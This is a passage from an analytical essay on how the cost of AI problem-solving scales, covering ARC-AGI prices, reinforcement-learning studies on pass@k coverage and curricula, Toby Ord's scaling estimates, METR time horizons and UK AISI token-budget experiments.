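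Astra still cost far more per game than human testers. If its run covered the same 55 games as the test of Opus 4.8, it cost about $340 a game in OpenAI's harness at high effort. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Training, familiarity and uncertain prices

One objection is that developers trained their models for the test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, or about 300 puzzles. OpenAI researcher Rythm Garg said that these were a tiny part of the training data and that the team did no further tuning for ARC. The released o3, which had no direct training on the puzzles, scored 53 per cent at medium effort, compared with 75.7 per cent for the preview. But The Decoder reports that the released model was also smaller and used less computation, so we can't tell from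 the gap how much the training puzzles helped.

Familiarity with the benchmark is harder to rule out. ARC-AGI-1 had been public for five years by the time of the o3 test, and the training data of any later model probably includes many discussions of it. Companies also build systems specifically for the benchmark. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one by Poetiq, which reported 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, above the human average of 60 per cent. A critic objected that the approach was specific to ARC and might not work on other tasks.

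The results table gives some support to this worry. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5 per cent on those of ARC-AGI-2, but 7.8 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of the low score on the games, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings the model scored only 38.3 per cent on the public ones.

If familiarity did lower the price, some of the cost has moved to training. Training can make a model's first attempt much better, but the price per puzzle doesn't include it.

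The prices are also uncertain. The o3 preview was never sold, so its cost is estimated from other models' prices. The first published cost of a six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles was $6,677 (Willison, 2024). ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772, which matches the much higher price of o1-pro. At the o3-pro price, which ARC Prize now uses for the other runs, it would cost about $8,900. List prices also include profit margins or subsidies that outsiders can't see. Errors of this size could greatly change a 54-fold fall, but they are too small to explain an 8,800-fold one.

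### What a falling price can show

Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 71 per cent of the time. If a perfect verifier checks only the finished attempts, the model needs about 940 of them on average to solve the puzzle. Making tokens a thousand times cheaper lowers the price of a solution a thousandfold. Raising the success rate per step to 99 per cent lowers it almost as much, because the model then needs only 1.2 attempts on average.

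The two changes have similar effects on this puzzle but not on one with 40 steps. There, the more accurate model needs about 1.5 attempts, while the old model needs about 890,000. Even with the cheaper tokens, those attempts cost as much as 890 did before. Cheaper tokens can't account for most of the fall in price on ARC-AGI-1. That case looks more like the improvement in accuracy, so the exponent was not a fixed property of those puzzles.

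ARC's puzzles come without a count of the steps they require, so how cost grows on the next set of problems remains an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to test successive models in the same harness on puzzles of one kind at increasing depths. If prices fell by the same factor at every depth, attempts would only have become cheaper, whereas a faster fall for the deeper puzzles would mean that the newer models had a smaller exponent.

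## Reinforcement learning and the cost of finding solutions during training

Newer models matched o3's ARC-AGI scores with far fewer tokens, so some of the search that o3 repeated on every puzzle may now happen during training. If searching once during training greatly reduces the compute needed for later answers, exponential growth in search matters much less, because a developer can spread the compute for one training run over millions of answers.

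The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An update then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the strength of the push on each solution depends on its advantage:

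advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight solutions is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong solution's is about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success. The model then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

A small improvement in per-step success can save many attempts later. Raising the per-step success rate from p to p′ divides the expected number of attempts at a d-step problem by (p′/p)^d. On a 100-step problem, going from 0.90 to 0.91 cuts the expected attempts by two-thirds, from about 38,000 to 12,500, and going to 0.95 cuts them to about 170. Even if the training used as much compute as ten million attempts, the improvement to 0.95 would save that much after about 270 such problems. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives theoretical support for using training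 to reduce later search. Once search has found the rare links between clusters of ideas, training can make the model more likely to use them or pass a compressed version of them to a smaller model.

A model can't earn a reward for a solution it never samples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every solution in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each step has probability p = 0.9 of being correct, a group of eight has a 65 per cent chance of containing a correct solution to a 20-step problem, but only about one chance in 4,700 for a 100-step problem. Exponential growth may therefore return during training, in the number of samples needed to find the first correct solution.

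### Comparing trained models with their base models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They compared the coverage (pass@k) of trained models with that of their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning. If training only makes solutions the base model can already find more likely, the base model should catch up when both get enough attempts.

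For mathematics, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with several publicly released models trained from them. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with pictures. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

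The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
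| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Even at the end of training, one attempt by the trained model was far less likely to succeed than 256 attempts by the base model, so training had replaced only part of the base model's search.

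Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do, but their results do not all support this. On the easier MATH problems, all six training algorithms they compared gave slightly higher coverage at 256 attempts than the base model's 96.2 per cent. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which fits their conclusion, but they tested this on only two problems.

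Exploration may be harder in language than in board games. A Go program can begin with random moves, because even a random game has a winner. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so training has to start from the base model, and the solutions sampled are the kind that model already tends to produce. In one experiment, increasing the number of solutions per group from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one given enough attempts.

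Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. R1 had already found those solutions, so the distilled model didn't have to.

### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

One reply is that the base models guessed some of their correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model for up to 1,024 attempts.

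Another language model judged the reasoning, with some checks by people. Accepting bad reasoning would mostly have helped the base model, which guesses more often, so such errors can't explain the trained model's lead. But the judge may have rejected sound solutions that the base model wrote untidily. Yue and colleagues had also read some solutions, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. They saw the same crossing on programming tasks, where a guess has little chance of passing the tests.

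Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof assumes that a group contains both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover problems for which the model has never found a solution.

The limit on answer length is a more serious problem for these comparisons. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared a trained model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with its base model at three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 30.6 per cent of its attempts and the trained model in 12.2 per cent, and their curves did not cross. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing was statistically reliable only at 32,000. A tight limit can therefore hide a crossing by cutting off more of the base model's attempts.

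Yang also re-examined four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of these reversals narrowly passed his test for statistical reliability, and it failed once he corrected for the number of models tested. The reversals may still be real, since his simulations indicate that a thousand problems are often too few to detect small losses.

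He then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

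Only the two smaller models' losses were statistically reliable. ProRL is the most relevant case because its developers argued in 2025 that earlier experiments had stopped before real exploration could begin and had often covered only one subject. Longer training gave ProRL a larger advantage on the first attempt than DeepScaleR had from the same base model, but it did not prevent a loss at 128 attempts.

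### What happens to individual problems

The averages combine very different effects on individual problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

On problems that the base model solved just once in 128 or 256 attempts and the trained model could still solve, training made success two to seven times as likely, by the median for each pair of models. But training pushed the success rate to zero on 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model had solved, and Yang finds that this small group accounts for the whole loss at large numbers of attempts. On these problems, the trained model kept returning the same wrong answer, and it still could not solve most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from.

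A sevenfold improvement is valuable, but on a 100-step problem it requires raising p only from 0.90 to about 0.918. For most hard problems, then, this training made the search take several times less computation, but still a lot. On a small minority of these problems, extra attempts became useless.

Yang also used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in four ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, as the distilled model did in Yue and colleagues' tests.

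In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further practice can't increase pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

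Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1, so training on a group of failures could still make those wrong answers less likely and leave more probability for other answers.

This is good evidence that the loss of coverage is avoidable, but weaker evidence that a model can learn from problems it has no practical chance of solving, since a model with a 10 per cent success rate on a problem still fails eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues also report that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, though a larger number changed from solvable to unsolved. Some of the changes in both directions may be luck, because a problem with a success rate of one in 256 has about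 a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

Two smaller results point in opposite directions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model, always giving its most probable answer, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 samples. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that use tools. On one category of tasks, the trained model solved slightly fewer than the untrained one with a single attempt at each, but more with 64 attempts (81 per cent against 77), the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. But in another category the models differed by up to 5 points in no consistent order, so a 4-point lead isn't strong evidence.

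All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, because training is expensive. They show what common recipes do to such models, but larger training runs may not have the same ceiling.

### Learning to combine skills

A model may be able to do every part of a hard problem even if it has never sampled a complete solution. Training could then teach the model to combine the parts, without having to search for the full solution from scratch.

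*Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Models trained on pairs were much better at chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 per cent of those chains, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary training. If all the parts are equally hard, success on each part rose from about 74 to 89 per cent, and a chain of ten would need between three and four attempts instead of about 21.

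Training on separate skills seems to transfer less well. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills and tested them on problems that combined two. The gains on the separate skills did not reliably carry over, and the models did not improve at all on problems combining greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. The contrast suggests that models need practice in combining skills, even after learning each one separately.

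The shape of a solution also affects how easily models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) followed models learning Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues also used. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with unfamiliar structures. But the models mastered shallow solutions, which split the work evenly between subtasks, before deep and lopsided ones, and some lopsided kinds stayed unreliable. Long chains of dependent steps are therefore among the last things this training improves, although the exponential cost is greatest for them.

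### Shortening the first search

A curriculum starts with easier problems so that the model can earn rewards early. Suppose practice on 20-step problems raises p from 0.90 to 0.97. A group of eight attempts at a 100-step problem then has a 32 per cent chance of containing a success, up from one in 4,700, and the model no longer needs an average of 38,000 attempts to find one. The benefit depends on whether the improvement carries over from short problems to long ones.

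Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a graph with ten branches of ten points each, joined at the centre. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Choosing a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed one time in ten, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never produced a correct path, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it.

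Mixing in graphs with five branches of five points solved the problem. Much easier graphs did not help. The model learned to try only two branches before answering when the added graphs had two long branches, and to look up the answer in the list of connections when they had five very short ones. A mixture of all four kinds also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which examples are the right difficulty. The experiment used one small model and one puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh say it is unclear how far the result extends to mathematics or programming.

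They also tried partial rewards, which give credit for individual steps. One method, VinePPO, rewards each step according to how much it raises the chance of finishing correctly. It estimates that chance from sampled completions, much as Bachmann and colleagues did. On a small graph that the model already solved about 20 per cent of the time, VinePPO needed fewer training rounds than ordinary GRPO-style training, although each round took longer. On the hard graph, every completion failed, so every estimate was zero and VinePPO gave no partial credit.

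Estimating progress with a stronger model did not help either. Two models that solved the hard graph 65 and 85 per cent of the time gave usable signals on about half of the steps or slightly more, but the student's output often degenerated into repeated characters. A fourth method, which encourages variety by rewarding the model for at least one success in a group of attempts, also failed. Partial rewards can speed up learning once a model has some successes, but in this experiment they did not produce a first success.

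A teacher can supply solutions to problems at the edge of a model's ability. Cai and colleagues identified such problems by sampling up to 256 solutions to each problem with three different random seeds. A teacher wrote solutions to 20 of them, the model imitated those solutions, and reinforcement learning followed. After up to three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few teacher solutions evidently helped a lot, but identifying suitable problems could take 768 samples per problem in each round.

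*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) uses a teacher's solution in another way, called backward chaining. The student starts near the end of the solution and tries to finish it, then starts earlier as it succeeds. With 90 of 100 steps already in place, a student with p = 0.9 finishes correctly about 35 per cent of the time, so it earns rewards from the start. This divides the search into a series of short searches, and the attempts they require add up instead of multiplying. On average across nine benchmarks, training this way on 128 problems that the base model had failed 64 times in a row matched or beat ordinary training on 2,000 problems.

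When the student can't use a complete solution, smaller problems may help. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher splits a hard problem into easier ones that teach the necessary skills. The method then checks whether seeing the solved subproblems helps a student with the original problem. If it doesn't, the teacher splits the problem again. This check is useful because a subproblem can be easy without teaching anything relevant, as happened with the two-branch graphs.

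But *MagicBeanStalk* discards a problem if none of its teachers can solve it, and backward chaining needs a complete solution to start from. These methods make it easy to teach a model a solution that some model or person has already found. For an unsolved problem, a model would have to invent useful subproblems itself, and the evidence that models can do this is much weaker. In the experiments by Meyerson and colleagues, for example, the model only had to split up multiplications.

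### Ord's estimate and Epoch's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate how much reinforcement learning improves a model for each extra unit of computation. His evidence comes mainly from two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One shows accuracy on AIME rising with training compute, and the other with compute at the time of use. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale covering roughly a hundredfold range.

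According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord takes the second slope to be half the first. The same improvement then requires twice as many tenfold increases in training compute, so matching 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He found broadly similar patterns in o3's training curve and in comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5.

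The estimate is sensitive to small differences in slope. Taken literally, the approximate percentages imply about 4,300 times as much training, not 10,000.

Even at Ord's rate, training a popular model more could take less total computation than using more computation on each answer. Increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold saves 99 units of computation on every answer that would otherwise have needed 100. The total savings exceed the extra training computation once the model has given about 101 times as many of these answers as the original run's computation could have produced at one unit each.

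That calculation assumes that answers stay the same length, though. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought well, and users pay for those chains with every query. If so, training would make long searches more productive but wouldn't shorten them. Epoch AI largely agrees, and adds that when a model can already solve a task with more time, giving it that time is often more efficient than training it further. It also says that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computation at the time of use.

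Epoch AI is more sceptical of the 10,000 figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the graphs have few points, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If o1's training slope doubled, matching a hundredfold increase in computation during use would take only about 100 times as much training.

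Its other objection is that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI previously estimated that prices were falling much faster, but it now considers those estimates poor evidence on this question because they left out reasoning models. It also warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, which can be unreliable on other tasks.

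One of its examples bears on whether training can replace search. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, and the cost fell about threefold. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much, so the whole saving came from using fewer tokens. This is what one would expect if training had replaced part of the search, although a larger or better base model could have had the same effect.

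## Long tasks and the tokens and dollars they require

FrontierMath problems have no known length, so their token counts can't show how cost grows with task length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line and choosing its own next step. METR's 50 per cent time horizon for an agent is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes.

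*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. METR has since expanded its set to 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, 66 software actions that take less than a minute, and five research-engineering projects. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

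### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 per cent horizon. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

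This is the formula p^d with hours in place of steps. If an agent's half-life is one hour, a 10-hour task takes 2^10, or 1,024, attempts on average for each success. Doubling the half-life to two hours reduces that to 32 attempts, and doubling it again reduces it to about 6. The agent with the one-hour half-life does the equivalent of 10,240 hours of human work for each success if every attempt runs to the end. Stopping each attempt at its first fatal mistake would reduce the total to about 1,480 hours, still almost 150 times the length of the task.

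A longer half-life makes a given task much cheaper, but cost still explodes on longer tasks. The agent with a four-hour half-life needs 1,024 attempts for a 40-hour task. Doubling the half-life, like halving the error rate per step, doubles the length of task that an agent can complete with the same number of attempts. On METR's original trend, the half-life would have doubled in seven months.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 19 minutes; METR estimated it at 15 minutes.

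### How well a constant failure rate fits

Ord compared his curve with METR's data for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He called the evidence suggestive and left a formal test to later work. The curve did not fit the results for people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which on his curve implies a success rate of about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent.

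As Ord points out, mixing people of different ability could produce this pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate, and mixing tasks of different difficulty could do the same for agents. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. It then completes about 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 9 per cent of 10-hour tasks. The second figure is far higher than a single half-life fitted to the first would give, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are the easier ones.

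Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k = 1, this is Ord's model, with a constant failure rate. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate of agents is probably not constant. Hamilton reads the result as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, but the fit alone doesn't show this, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also give a k below 1.

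METR uses a third curve, a logistic one, in which each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on its original tasks was roughly 0.6, which makes the factor e^0.6, or about 1.8. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven, with a slight overall preference for the logistic. But the three curves imply very different numbers of attempts per success on long tasks:

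| Task length, in 50% horizons | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 10^30 | 59,000 | 55 |

With the logistic curve, the number of attempts does not grow exponentially. The data contain too few long tasks to show which curve is right. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best models had reached in 2025. The curves also differ on easy tasks. According to Ord, the 99 per cent horizon is a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with the logistic. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two apart there.

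The table also assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. The logistic curve gives a success rate of about 12 per cent for tasks ten horizons long, but if the agent always solves the same 12 per cent and fails the rest, repeated attempts won't solve any more of them.

Nguyen and Fithian give each task its own difficulty and allow the results of an agent's repeated runs on the same task to be correlated. Using results from 26 agents, they find that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and that outside this range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. A curve with this flat stretch predicted held-out results better than METR's curve did. In this range, at least, the number of chances to fail does not grow in proportion to human time. If agents failed at a constant rate per human minute, one that completes half of all 3-minute tasks would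 complete only one in a thousand 30-minute tasks.

### Raising the token budget

Time horizons usually come from runs with one budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined what happens when the budget changes. The study used seven benchmarks and up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of the models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were run on the five main benchmarks. For the other two, both cyber tests, the researchers reused earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other.

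A run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting both the text the model read and the text it wrote. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other it learned only that the system had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, except on the cyber tests, which had only the feedback condition.

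The table gives averages for the main benchmarks. The gain is the increase in score, in percentage points, from the upper end of the budgets typical of other evaluations to the largest budget here. The last two columns compare the coverage of one long run with that of ten shorter runs that split the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual and largest budget, tokens | Gain | One long run | Ten short runs |
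|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64K, 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16K, 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting budget, because evaluators already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly changed even when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

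The FrontierMath figures are uncertain. There were only 12 tasks, so each is worth more than 8 points. The average gain is about one and a half tasks, and the advantage of ten short runs is a third of a task. The gain also varied greatly between models, with a spread of 11 points around the average. The tasks come from the public part of the benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have been trained on them.

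A model's performance curve counts as flat here if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget runs out. By this definition, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, while all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the newer ones mostly kept improving. On a set of 71 cyber tasks, the success rates of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that models solved around 8 per cent of these tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

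When a curve went flat, the agent had usually started repeating itself rather than run out of tokens. A run was ended when a judging model found that three or more answers in a row were essentially the same. In the condition with feedback, this rule accounts for about 86 per cent of the failed runs on FrontierMath, 92 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and 99 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, but only 61 per cent on TerminalBench. These agents kept returning to the same answer even though they had been told it was wrong and had most of their budget left. Some might have found a new idea if the rule had let them continue, but extra tokens do little to help a model that keeps proposing the same thing.

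Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model knew which answers were wrong and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Even without feedback, the study measures coverage, counting a run as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

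Ten short runs beat one long run on average at the largest budgets, but each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting the budget began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, although a difference on 12 tasks is weak evidence for any single model.

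*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on four open-ended benchmarks. After an agent had summarised its earlier work a few times, its Elo rating rose no faster than it would have from making independent attempts and keeping the best. The paper proves that the rating from independent attempts grows with the logarithm of compute. Expert humans in programming contests improved faster than that. On a packing problem, three sessions sharing a budget of 100 million tokens beat one long session with the same budget by 264 Elo points, and beat ten short sessions by 355.

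The study by McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved them more consistently on five. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Progress on those two came from a higher chance of success rather than shorter solutions, whereas most of the saving on ARC-AGI-1 came from using fewer tokens.

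### Tokens and human time

AISI also compared the tokens agents used with the time people need for the same tasks. It used results from 20 models on 211 of METR's software tasks and from 11 models on 78 cyber tasks. For each task, it took the successful run with the fewest tokens. In both sets, this minimum token count follows a power law in human time with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2.

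In a power law, each doubling of the length multiplies the cost by a fixed factor. In exponential growth, each additional hour does. The two can be almost the same for short tasks and then separate enormously. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, longer tasks take:

| Task length | Power law, exponent 0.7 | Power law, exponent 1.0 | Doubling with every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.6 million | 2 million | 2 million |
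| 5 hours | 3.1 million | 5 million | 16 million |
| 10 hours | 5.0 million | 10 million | 512 million |
| 40 hours | 13 million | 40 million | 5 × 10^17 |

AISI's result counts tokens only in successful runs, so it does not rule out exploding cost once failures are included. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour and uses 1 million tokens for each hour's worth of work. A successful run on a 10-hour task uses 10 million tokens, as a power law with exponent 1 predicts. The 1,023 failed attempts that precede it on average use another 10 billion. Ord's model of how often runs succeed is therefore compatible with AISI's power law for the length of successful runs.

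Still, at least one model solved each of these tasks within a limited number of runs, so none of them can have needed thousands of attempts from every model. The analysis leaves out the tasks that no model solved, which might have needed that many, and this can make the power law look flatter than it is. Suppose 10-hour tasks need between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a median of about 32 million. With a limit of 50 million tokens, agents solve 57 per cent of them, and the median among the solved tasks is only about 7 million. One-hour tasks mostly fit within the limit, so they keep their true median.

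Another bias works in the opposite direction, making long tasks look more expensive relative to short ones. Many models solve the short tasks, so the minimum for each comes from many successful runs and is likely to be very low. A long task may have only one successful run, which may not be an efficient one. Determining which bias is larger would require data from the failed runs.

AISI's illustration doesn't match its exponent. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. A thousandfold increase from a minute to an hour implies an exponent of about 1.7, and the same increase from an hour to a 40-hour week implies about 1.9. The illustration may describe typical runs rather than those that use the fewest tokens, but AISI hasn't yet published the full analysis. With an exponent near 2, token use would still follow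 a power law, but a much steeper one, and doubling a task's length would require almost four times as many tokens.

For individual tasks, the time a human would need is at best a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on 500 software repairs with experts' estimates of how long each would take a developer, and found a rank correlation of 0.32. About 7 per cent of the repairs estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair estimated at over an hour, and 11 per cent of those estimated at over an hour used fewer than the average repair estimated at under 15 minutes. Most of the estimates fall within a narrow range, so a trend that is clear across tasks from a minute to a day long could easily be faint here.

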